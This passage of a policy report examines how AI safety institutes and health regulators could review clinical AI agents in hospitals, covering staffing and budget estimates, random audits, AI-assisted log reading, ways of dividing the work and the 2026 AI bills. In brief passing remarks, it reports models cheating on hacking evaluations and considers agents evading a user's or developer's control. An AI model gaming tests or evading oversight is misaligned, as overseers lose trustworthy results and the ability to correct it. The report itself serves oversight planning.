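| Check | What an institute could do by invitation | What needs inspection power |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions and prompts | Compare the settings with the hospital's policy | Get earlier settings that the hospital would rather not show |
| Record system and patients | Run programs on the logs and count missed warnings | Confirm that nobody removed records first |
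| Updates | Compare old and new versions on stored cases | Make a developer disclose a change it did not announce |
| Staff checking | Plant errors, or arrange blind second reviews | Examine review times after an injury, against the hospital's wishes |
| Incidents | Analyse reports that the hospital shares | Trace one injury through an unwilling developer, vendor and hospital |

The power to inspect matters most after a serious failure, when lawyers may advise everyone to share nothing. Granting permission with conditions is a useful middle course between compulsory inspection and voluntary sharing. Doctronic agreed to provide monthly reports and open its decision logs to review in return for relief from Utah's rules, and the state is required by statute to audit the pilot. If Doctronic stops cooperating, Utah can end the agreement and the relief with it. An institute could take part in such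 an audit as an expert invited by the state.

Invitations also produce a biased sample. The companies in the Airlock applied to join, and the MHRA picked seven of 51. Hospitals that invite an institute in will probably have better logs and more attentive physicians than others, so an error rate measured there would understate the rate elsewhere.

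## How many systems could an institute review with its staff and budget?

A team of 20 could review perhaps five base models, ten vendors' agents and 36 hospitals a year. If 2,000 American hospitals use clinical agents, those 36 are less than 2% of them. CAISI probably has only 20 to 30 technical staff for all its work, so it could not spare such a team. UK AISI could, but it would have to reassign up to a fifth of its technical staff.

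### Budgets and staff

Congress gave CAISSI up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The think tank IFP puts that year's budget at about $15 million, because CAISSI also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over the two years that ended in September. In November, ABC News still reported the allocation as $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counts the loan and puts UK AISI's budget at almost six times CAISSI's. Both comparisons imply a UK AISI budget of roughly $80–90 million.

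UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, according to its parent department, DSIT. CAISSI's number has to be estimated from its budget. IFP assumes each employee costs about $350,000 a year, then adds 10% for other overheads and a further 18% for contractors and computing. At those rates, $10 million pays for about 22 people and $15 million for about 33. IFP expects six to ten technical staff for every support worker, so between 19 and 30 of these people would be technical staff. This is consistent with Transformer's report that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISSI.

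NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes six small teams. Five do some kind of testing or measurement, and the sixth manages partnerships and writes guidelines. The Applied Systems team studies how AI performs in real settings after deployment, so it would be the natural choice to review AI used in hospitals. NIST mentions software engineers, research scientists, measurement scientists and experts in cybersecurity and biosecurity among the staff, but no clinicians. None of the teams was hiring at the end of September.

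CAISSI may get more money. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, NIST asked for $16 million on top of a base of $11 million. The increase would pay for 34 new posts, including five AI evaluation scientists and two specialists in offensive hacking, but no doctors, nurses or pharmacists.

In June, the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year for CAISSI until 2032. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew that amendment and a proposal to lift the bill's cap on the number of technical experts CAISSI could hire. IFP estimates that CAISSI needs $84 million a year to do everything the White House's AI Action Plan asks of it.

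An institute has quicker ways to get clinical expertise. IFP points out that other agencies can buy evaluation work from CAISI or lend it staff. A few physicians on loan from the health department would probably help a review of the renewal agent more than the same number of extra AI researchers.

### Three leaders in four months

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, took over that month and resigned in July.

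In *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, Bennet (2026) reports that a Commerce Department official said Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November.

Two people familiar with CAISSI's work told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models and doing research despite the turnover. But a hospital review could take months to arrange, and a hospital's lawyers might hesitate to sign an agreement with an institute whose next director could drop the project. The planned transfer of three senior officials to the White House would also affect about a tenth of its small staff. Those officials might keep doing the same work, but they would be doing it for people with other priorities.

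### An estimate for a team of 20

This estimate assumes that 2,000 of the roughly 6,000 hospitals in the United States use at least one clinical agent, and that reviewers examine one agent at each hospital they visit. The review times are also assumptions, since no institute has published a review of a clinical system in use. A person-week is one person working for one week.

| Review | Work involved | Assumed time |
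|---|---|---|
| Base model | Five people spend eight weeks writing medical cases, running them and checking the results | 40 person-weeks |
| Vendor's agent | Four people spend six weeks testing a copy in a simulated record system | 24 person-weeks |
| Hospital | Two people spend five weeks arranging access, checking settings, reading logs and writing up | 10 person-weeks |

After holidays, training and other duties, each reviewer might have 40 weeks a year for reviews, so a team of 20 would have 800 person-weeks. Five base models would take 200 of them and ten vendors' agents 240. The remaining 360 would be enough for 36 of the 2,000 hospitals, or 1.8%, each year, so a hospital could expect a visit about once every 55 years.

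If the team only visited hospitals, it could visit 80 of the 2,000 each year, or 4%. Visiting all of them every year would take 500 reviewers, who would cost $175 million at IFP's rate of $350,000 each. That is more than 17 times what Congress gave CAISI. The team would need 48 years to test all 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices at 24 person-weeks each, though most of them are not agents.

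The next table shows how many hospitals the team could visit after reviewing the five models and ten agents, when one assumption is halved or doubled and the others stay the same. The share of hospitals using agents is in brackets.

| Assumption | Halved | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 20 reviewers | 0 | 116 (5.8%) |
| 10 person-weeks per hospital | 72 (3.6%) | 18 (0.9%) |
| 24 person-weeks per vendor's agent | 48 (2.4%) | 12 (0.6%) |
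| 40 person-weeks per base model | 46 (2.3%) | 16 (0.8%) |
| 2,000 hospitals with agents | 36 (3.6%) | 36 (0.9%) |

Team size matters most. Ten reviewers would run out of time before they finished reviewing the models and agents, while 40 could visit more than three times as many hospitals as 20. But none of these changes brings the share of hospitals visited above 6%.

The assumed review times may well be too short. NIST aims to publish four evaluations of frontier models in fiscal 2027 without the budget increase, or eight with it. If 20 people worked only on four evaluations a year, each evaluation would take 200 person-weeks, five times the figure in the estimate. The true figure is probably lower, because CAISI's staff have many other duties and don't publish every test. If each review did take 200 person-weeks, the team could review four base models a year and nothing else.

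Other review programmes have also been small. Britain's AI Airlock took seven products in a year, and the latest announced round of HIPAA audits covered 50 organisations and only part of one rule.

CAISSI could more realistically spare three people, or 120 person-weeks a year. They could review either two base models and one vendor's agent, or 12 hospitals.

### Test the popular models first

An institute could cope with the shortage by reviewing the few base models that many clinical agents share. If most of the agents in American hospitals run on five models, the team could review all five in a quarter of its working year, and a single finding could help hundreds of hospitals.

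If each of the five developers released three updates during the year, full reviews of all 20 versions would take up all 800 person-weeks. The institute could save time by rerunning the same medical cases on each update instead. If a rerun took 10 person-weeks, the five original reviews and 15 reruns would take 350 person-weeks. The AI Security Institute has released a tool called optstop that reduces the computing needed by ending a test once its estimates are precise enough, but people still have to interpret the results.

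Access could also limit what CAISI can review, because it cannot properly review a popular closed model if the developer refuses to cooperate. In March, NIST listed agreements with three frontier labs. In May, the Commerce Department removed a section about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website without explaining why.

Even if every developer cooperated, this approach would miss faults in the vendor's software, the hospital's settings and the physicians' checks. It would also miss hospitals that use a less popular model or an old version of a popular one.

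### Or pick hospitals at random

Tax authorities audit some returns at random to estimate how much tax people fail to pay. Financial auditors check a sample of a company's transactions instead of all of them. An institute could likewise inspect a sample of hospitals to find faults in settings and staff checks that laboratory tests don't cover.

Reviewing a small sample is a good way to find common problems. If 10% of hospitals let their agent send prescriptions without the required approval, a random sample of 36 has a 98% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% do, the chance falls to 30%. If a single hospital out of 2,000 has a dangerous setting, the sample will almost certainly miss it.

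The sample would also give a rough national estimate. If nine of the 36 hospitals, or 25%, kept logs too incomplete to reconstruct a renewal, the national share would probably be between 14% and 41%. Even with that wide range, a regulator could conclude that poor logs are a common problem. If all 36 had good logs, as many as 8% of hospitals nationally, or about 160, could still have poor ones.

Random visits can also reveal faults in base models, but only after patients have been exposed to them. If an update made agents drop one interaction warning in 50, 36 hospitals that would each normally get 20 such warnings a month would miss about 14 a month in total. Reviewers could spot the pattern by comparing the hospitals' logs, but a test before the update might have prevented the missed warnings.

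The institute could improve the sample by giving busy hospitals a higher chance of selection, as financial auditors often do with large transactions. A fault at a hospital with 500 renewals a day can hurt more people than the same fault at a hospital with five. The reviewers would have to correct for the extra weight on busy hospitals when they calculated national figures.

The main obstacle is that CAISSI, unlike tax authorities, cannot insist on an audit. If half the chosen hospitals refused, the sample would no longer be random, because those with bad logs or careless approval would have the most reason to refuse. The threat of a visit would not change much either, because a hospital would have a 1.8% chance of selection and could decline if chosen.

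Popular models are therefore the better place for CAISSI to start, because it already has the skills to review them and doesn't need inspection powers to do so. It could spend any spare time on the vendors' agents that handle the most patients. Random visits are worth the expense only if a body with legal powers chooses the hospitals and can make them take part.

### Could AI read the logs?

Agent logs take a long time to read. IFP notes that evaluators already have to go through hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to check whether it solved a problem properly or the question was flawed. Evaluators can't safely skip this step, because the AI Security Institute reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability.

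Suppose each hospital takes 10 person-weeks: two to arrange access, two to check settings and interview staff, four to read logs and two to write up. If AI cut the reading time by 90%, each hospital would take 6.4 person-weeks and the team could visit 56 hospitals instead of 36. Even if AI did all the reading, the team could visit only 60, because the other work would still take six person-weeks per hospital.

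To review more hospitals, the institute would have to speed up the rest of the review. A standard access agreement might cut the time spent arranging access from two person-weeks to half a person-week, and AI could help draft the findings in one person-week instead of two. With these changes and faster log reading, each hospital would take 3.9 person-weeks. The team could then visit 92 hospitals a year, which is still under 5% of those with agents.

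AI may be more useful for making each review more thorough. At three minutes per renewal, people could read about 3,200 renewals in four person-weeks. An agent that handles 50 a day produces more than 18,000 a year, so people working without AI would read less than a fifth of them. An AI reader could read them all and pass the suspicious ones to a physician.

False alarms would take up some of the time saved. If 1% of a year's 18,250 renewals contained an error and the AI reader did as well as the strongest grader in Ghafouri's study, it would give about four warnings for each real error, or up to 730 in total. A physician could check them in about a week. The institute would still need to plant errors in the logs to estimate how many the AI reader missed. Real hospital logs may also be harder to read than the study's simulated ones.

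Some of the software already exists. The AI Security Institute's free tools include Inspect Scout, which analyses records of agents' work, and Transect, which helps people choose which parts of a record to investigate and then check their interpretation against the record. The institute has also published a statistical method for measuring how reliable AI graders are.

It developed these tools for AI evaluations, so an institute would probably have to adapt them to each vendor's log format. The institute could then use the adapted tools at every hospital that runs that vendor's agent, as long as the format stayed the same. If a log leaves out failed tool calls, an AI reading it would miss them, just as a human would.

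## How could institutes and health regulators divide the work?

Health regulators could keep the power to stop or correct a clinical agent, while institutes develop tests and examine the base models that many agents share. This division fits existing law best. NIST has worked with the US health department in roughly this way before, with mixed results. Other arrangements would give more of the work to private assessors, an independent investigator or the institutes themselves. The main AI proposals of 2026 would borrow parts of these arrangements, but they focus on catastrophes and would barely apply to hospitals.

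### NIST's earlier work with the health department

NIST published its first guide to the HIPAA Security Rule in 2005. Marron (2024) updated it in *Implementing the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) Security Rule*, with a lot of help from Nick Heesters of the Office for Civil Rights, which enforces the rule. For each standard in the rule, the guide lists the main activities, explains them and gives sample questions hospitals can ask themselves. On audit controls, for example, a hospital has to work out which activities its systems should record.

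Hospitals got technical advice that the enforcer had helped shape, and the enforcer did not need its own laboratory. But the guide is voluntary, and NIST warns that following it does not guarantee compliance. Congress added an incentive in 2021 by requiring the Office for Civil Rights, when it sets a fine, to consider whether the organisation had followed recognised security practices, including some of NIST's, for the previous year.

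The guide has also been slow to change. Marron's 2024 version replaced one from October 2008, when few American hospitals had full electronic records. NIST and the Office for Civil Rights could write a similar guide to agent logs, but they would have to revise it every year or so.

The second precedent came with stronger incentives. Under the HITECH Act of 2009, the government paid hospitals and doctors to use certified electronic record software, and later cut Medicare payments to those that did not use it. The health department set the certification criteria. NIST developed test methods, and its accreditation programme checked that the testing laboratories were competent. Separate bodies then certified the products. Nearly all American hospitals now use certified software.

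A certificate did not always mean that the software worked. In 2017 the health-records company eClinicalWorks paid $155 million to settle a federal case, with no finding of liability. The Justice Department alleged that the company had typed the 16 drug codes used in the certification test directly into its software, instead of enabling it to look up any drug. The department also alleged that the software did not reliably check for drug interactions.

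A vendor could do much the same by tuning a renewal agent to an institute's published cases, so an institute should keep some cases secret and replace them often. Congress had already recognized part of the problem in 2016, when it required developers of certified software to test their products in real settings too.

A newer agreement uses the government's buying power. In March 2026, CAISI signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for federal agencies. It covers USAi, a platform where agencies try out and buy AI tools. According to MeriTalk, the institute will choose and interpret benchmarks and do hands-on testing. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes plans for guidelines to assess systems before agencies deploy them and tools to measure their performance afterwards.

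The memorandum does not mention healthcare. But the federal government runs hospitals, including about 170 medical centres for veterans, and it can refuse to buy agents that don't meet its terms. The Department of Veterans Affairs could require an institute test and full access to the agent log in any contract for a renewal agent. Private hospitals could then copy these terms, though vendors that sell only to private hospitals could still refuse them.

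### Could health regulators do it all themselves?

There is a good case for leaving the institutes out. Health regulators already have legal powers and employ people who understand medicine. ai@cam argues that hospitals need to know whether a model is "being used safely, here, by these people, for this purpose", as well as whether the model itself is safe. AI laboratories have no special insight into how it is being used. A second body would also request the same documents again, and each body could blame the other when a dangerous fault got through.

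Hiring the missing expertise would not cost much either. At IFP's figure of $350,000 a year each, ten AI testers would cost the FDA $3.5 million a year, about 0.05% of its budget of roughly $7 billion.

If health regulators did this testing themselves, the FDA, the Office for Civil Rights, Medicare and the 50 states would each need testers, and they would all end up testing the same few base models. They would also have to negotiate access with each developer, which CAISI and UK AISI have already done with several. Testing whether an attacker can hijack an agent takes skills that few health agencies need for anything else, and the institutes have already built those skills through their cybersecurity work.

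Rosie Benneyworth, interim chief executive of England's health safety investigator, said in HSSIB's September statement that managing AI's effects on safety "is not the responsibility of any one organisation". The work is shared, but one named body should have to make decisions such as whether hospitals can keep using the renewal agent if it starts dropping warnings. A health regulator is the natural choice, so the argument for leaving everything to health regulators is strongest for decisions and weakest for testing.

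### 1. An institute advises health regulators

In the version of the lisinopril case where the drug-interaction checker timed out and the vendor's software reported "no interactions found", the FDA would open an investigation under its own powers and obtain a copy of the agent. CAISSI's testers would run the agent in a simulated hospital, cut the connection to the checker and count how often the agent took the lack of a response to mean there were no interactions. The FDA would then decide whether to require a correction.

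This arrangement needs little or no new law. American agencies can pay one another for technical work, and British ministers can lend UK AISI's staff to the MHRA. The FDA must protect vendors' trade secrets, so it might need the vendor's permission to share the software with the testers, or it could bring them in as temporary staff. Governments could start within months and stop if the arrangement did not work. The vendor would deal with only one authority.

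The regulator's powers would limit the adviser, though. If the renewal agent is exempt from device law, as its American vendor could argue, the FDA has no case for CAISI to help with. The FDA might also never ask for advice, or might ignore it.

CAISI could avoid some of these problems by also working for the Office for Civil Rights and for states such as Utah. A regulator could agree to answer the institute's findings in writing, so that there would be a record if it ignored one. However, only Congress or the FDA can close the gap in device law.

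### 2. Regulators rely on an institute's review of each base model

An institute that reran the same medical cases on every update to a popular model would probably notice if prescription-renewal agents began to omit one drug-interaction warning in 50. It could send the result to every health regulator whose vendors use the model. The regulators would treat the result as evidence about the model and would still ask each vendor to test the finished product. In the United States, the findings could go into the confidential file that the FDA has suggested model developers keep with the agency.

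If ten vendors each had to commission a 40-person-week review of the same model, the work would take 400 person-weeks, compared with 40 for a single shared review. Small vendors might not be able to commission their own review, because a developer has little reason to give them special access.

The FDA could read test reports without any new power, but CAISI's agreements with developers keep the results confidential. CAISI and the developer would have to agree to share findings with health regulators, and preferably with vendors too. Congress would have to pass a law to make the tests compulsory, and even that might not be enough. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, examined a proposal for a mandatory CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could not have blocked a model, and developers could have released theirs if it missed its deadline, so the requirement's effect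 would have depended on CAISI's capacity to keep up.

A bigger worry is that it would become unclear who is responsible. The vendor might treat a good result for the model as clearance for its product, and the hospital might treat it as clearance for its own settings. After an injury, each could cite the institute's report in its defense.

The institute could reduce that risk by publishing counts, such as 6 dropped warnings in 300 cases for a named version of the model, and never issuing a pass or fail. Bad results would be more useful to regulators than good ones, because the institute's test doesn't cover the vendor's software or the hospital's settings.

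### 3. Accredited private assessors visit hospitals

In another version of the case, the hospital had not given the agent access to the cardiology clinic's medication list. Nobody testing the model or the vendor's product would have found that. Private assessors could find it by checking each hospital's settings and logs, if there were enough assessors. The institute would write the tests and accredit the assessors, as NIST did for the laboratories that tested record software.

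No institute will have the 500 or so reviewers needed for yearly visits to every hospital that uses an agent. If hospitals paid for their own reviews, each review would cost them about $87,500, assuming 10 person-weeks of work at IFP's staff costs. A large hospital could afford that, but a small rural one might not be able to.

The assessors could draw on a guide and a testing framework for healthcare agents that the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems, companies and researchers, published on 29 July 2026. CHAI (2026) recommends that an authenticated person approve an agent's output before it enters the health record, and that the record mark whatever the agent added or changed. It says hospitals should choose safety measures by asking clinicians how they would supervise a member of staff doing the same job, then account for mistakes that only software would make, such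 as carrying on silently when it should have stopped to ask. CHAI also advises against using an agent where simpler, fixed software would do.

CHAI reports on a health system that lets staff build software in approved low-code tools, which require little programming. The health system found about three times as many agents in those tools as uses that had passed formal review. An assessor who checked only the official list would miss most of its agents.

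The Joint Commission, a private non-profit that accredits most American hospitals, could bring the guidance into routine inspections. In September 2025 it and the coalition published voluntary guidance on using AI responsibly, covering governance, privacy, data security, monitoring, risk and bias, staff training and confidential reporting of safety events. They said a voluntary certification would follow.

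None of this needs new legislation while it stays voluntary. To make it mandatory, the health department could add a rule on AI agents to the conditions that hospitals must meet to treat Medicare patients. Medicare already accepts Joint Commission accreditation as evidence that a hospital meets these conditions.

Industry capture is a serious danger. Hospitals pay for their own accreditation, and eight of the nine organisations that led the coalition's work on agents are companies, several of which sell health software. One of them is Practice Fusion, a health records company that admitted in 2020 to taking kickbacks from an opioid maker in return for designing alerts that encouraged doctors to prescribe opioids. The companies should help write the tests because they know how these products work, but they should not decide what counts as passing.

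An institute could also test the assessors by sending each of them the same 50 agent logs, with a known number of planted faults, and withdrawing accreditation from any that missed too many. Assessors would then find it harder to compete by offering easy audits. However, the test would require agreement on what a good audit looks like, and CHAI acknowledges that there is no accepted gold standard yet for evaluating agents.

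The Institute for Security and Technology argues that, because there are only about five frontier labs, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private assessment market built from nothing. This argument is persuasive for base models, but much less so for AI agents used in thousands of hospitals.

### 4. An investigator finds causes but cannot punish

Suppose the agent's draft included the potassium warning, but the physician had sixty more drafts in the queue and approved a 90-day renewal anyway. If she expects to be punished, she has a strong reason to say that she read it carefully. An investigator would learn more if the physician could safely admit that nobody has time to read the drafts.

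England's HSSIB can demand evidence, but it does not assign blame or fine anyone, and most of what witnesses tell it is legally protected from disclosure. Organisations must respond to its recommendations but do not have to follow them. HSSIB would not need a new law to borrow testers from UK AISI and investigate an agent in an NHS hospital, but it might struggle to get documents from a model developer in California.

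The United States would need a statute to give an investigator similar powers over hospitals, vendors and developers. NIST's building-failure teams are a possible model, because the law lets them compel evidence and bars people from using their reports in lawsuits for damages. A healthcare version could investigate a single injury across all four layers, which no American body is now set up to do.

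It could also study near misses. In *AI Safety in Health Systems*, Joyce, Silcox and Economou-Zavlanos argue for better tracking of near misses as well as harm, and for hospitals to learn from one another's incidents. If a pharmacist in Ohio catches a dangerous lisinopril renewal by an AI agent, hospitals in other states that use the same agent should hear about it. Joyce and colleagues also warn of an "AI divide", because many health systems lack the expertise to monitor these tools. Those systems would benefit most from investigations done by someone else.

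Slow investigations would be a problem. NIST took three years to report on the collapse of the World Trade Center's twin towers and six to report on a third building. An agent's base model might be replaced several times during an investigation half that long, so the investigator would have to publish warnings as soon as it had a likely cause and correct them later if necessary.

Some patients would also feel cheated by an inquiry that blamed nobody. They could still sue, and regulators and licensing boards could still act, but all of them would have to gather their own evidence. Staff may well speak less freely to an investigator whose colleagues can punish their employer, which is a drawback of putting the investigator and the enforcer in one organisation to save money. In 2025 British ministers backed a plan to move HSSIB into the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, as a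 separate unit.

### 5. An institute gets the power to inspect

The four arrangements above work badly if a hospital outside a regulator's authority refuses to cooperate. Suppose the agent is exempt from device law, the hospital's IT staff built a way around the physician's approval step, and its lawyers will not release the log. An institute with inspection power could demand the log and the settings, and interview the people who changed them. It could also inspect hospitals chosen at random.

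Congress would have to pass a law specifying whom the institute could inspect, what it could take and how it must protect patients' records. Britain would need an act of Parliament.

Hospitals would object that they already have plenty of inspectors. The Office for Civil Rights, Medicare's surveyors and the state could all ask for the same log, possibly under different rules. Developers show the institutes unreleased models partly because the institutes cannot punish anyone, and some developers might share less with an enforcer. A new federal power to inspect hospitals would also worry many Americans, given the White House's growing involvement with CAISI.

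A health regulator could demand the log and bring the institute's testers along, which would be simpler than giving the institute its own inspection power. If the regulator lacks authority over the agent, Congress could extend that authority without creating a new inspector. Supporters of institute inspections could argue that tax authorities and aviation regulators both inspect companies and work with them. A separate inspection team could keep developers' confidential test results away from enforcement, which would help. Even so, giving an institute this power makes sense mainly where no health regulator is willing or able to do the job.

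### What the 2026 proposals would change

The main AI safety bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out how it would work. The largest developers would have to hire private assessors, called independent verification organisations, to judge whether the developers control catastrophic risks well enough. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would license the assessors. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and disobeying could bring fines of up to $10 million a day.

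The licensing scheme in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) resembles the third arrangement, but the assessors would visit AI developers instead of hospitals. The bill has stronger protections against capture than healthcare's voluntary programmes do. Assessors would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry. They could lose their licence if a model they had verified turned out to be unsafe, unless they had warned of the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. However, people injured in a catastrophe could sue a licensed assessor only for wilful misconduct.

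The renewal agent's mistakes would almost never count as catastrophic under the bill. A single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have helped with a weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. If a bad update made the agent forget a warning and put 60 patients in hospital with high potassium, the harm would meet the threshold, but forgetting a warning is not one of the listed behaviours. An agent that got round the hospital's approval step might arguably have evaded a user's control, but the harm would still have to meet the threshold.

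The bill could affect clinics indirectly, because an emergency order could cover fine-tuned versions of a model as well as the original, including those inside clinical agents. Hospitals would need a plan for handling renewals by hand again. The order could also be limited to particular uses, so the government could block a model's use for hacking while still allowing its use in hospitals.

Anthropic drafted a rival bill, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill would also require outside evaluators to assess catastrophic risk, but would let them certify themselves. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a court before blocking a model. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible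 price point". A hospital accreditation scheme without licensing would face the same pressure.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposing risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of AI development. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that government agencies or licensed third parties would do the testing, and that the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The tests would concentrate on biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Embedded evaluators would have access to a company's safety practices similar to an employee's. Such an evaluator at a clinical vendor might notice a checker that fails silently, but the plan covers only frontier AI companies.

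| Proposal | Who would test | Who could stop a model | Closest arrangement | Would it reach a clinic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private assessors | Commerce secretary | Private assessors, for developers only | Only if a model were suspended |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluators that certify themselves | A court, at the Commerce Department's request | Private assessors without accreditation | Only if a court blocked a model |
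| Amodei's November plan | Agencies or licensed third parties | The government | Model reviews, with power to block | Only if the government blocked a model |
| House science committee's CAISSI bill | CAISSI | Nobody new | Makes advice and model reviews easier to sustain | Only if a health agency asked for help |

The last bill in the table is the most useful for healthcare, though it is the least ambitious. It would write the institute into law, as Roll Call reported in June. A hospital or regulator could then sign a long-term agreement with less fear that the institute would disappear.

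Each of the broader proposals has opponents. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a larger draft, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). One safety group complained that the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). OpenAI supports the bill's independent audits (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

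Anthropic's draft bill drew the angriest response. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said it made him "viscerally angry" and argued that it could make dangerous models harder to stop than they are now. Anthropic promised changes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft left out some of what the company wanted (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

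*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's plan met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic. Some of the distrust concerns the plan's source. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a response to Amodei's earlier essay in September, Dave Karpf questioned whether the AI industry should police itself and noted that Anthropic was winning the commercial race. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised to act on AI. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation that Congress passes.

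LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending in a House committee. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless it passes first, so its sponsors will probably have to introduce it again. They could then add health regulators to the bodies that receive reports under it. The summary names the under secretary, the attorney general and state attorneys general, but not the FDA. Adding health regulators would be of limited use, because reports about weapons and runaway models would seldom help anyone find a missed potassium warning.

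The FRONTIER Act would stop states from writing their own catastrophic-risk rules for developers, but would let them keep their rules on how people deploy and use AI. Utah could therefore continue to set conditions for its prescription pilot, and California could still require labels on AI-written messages to patients.
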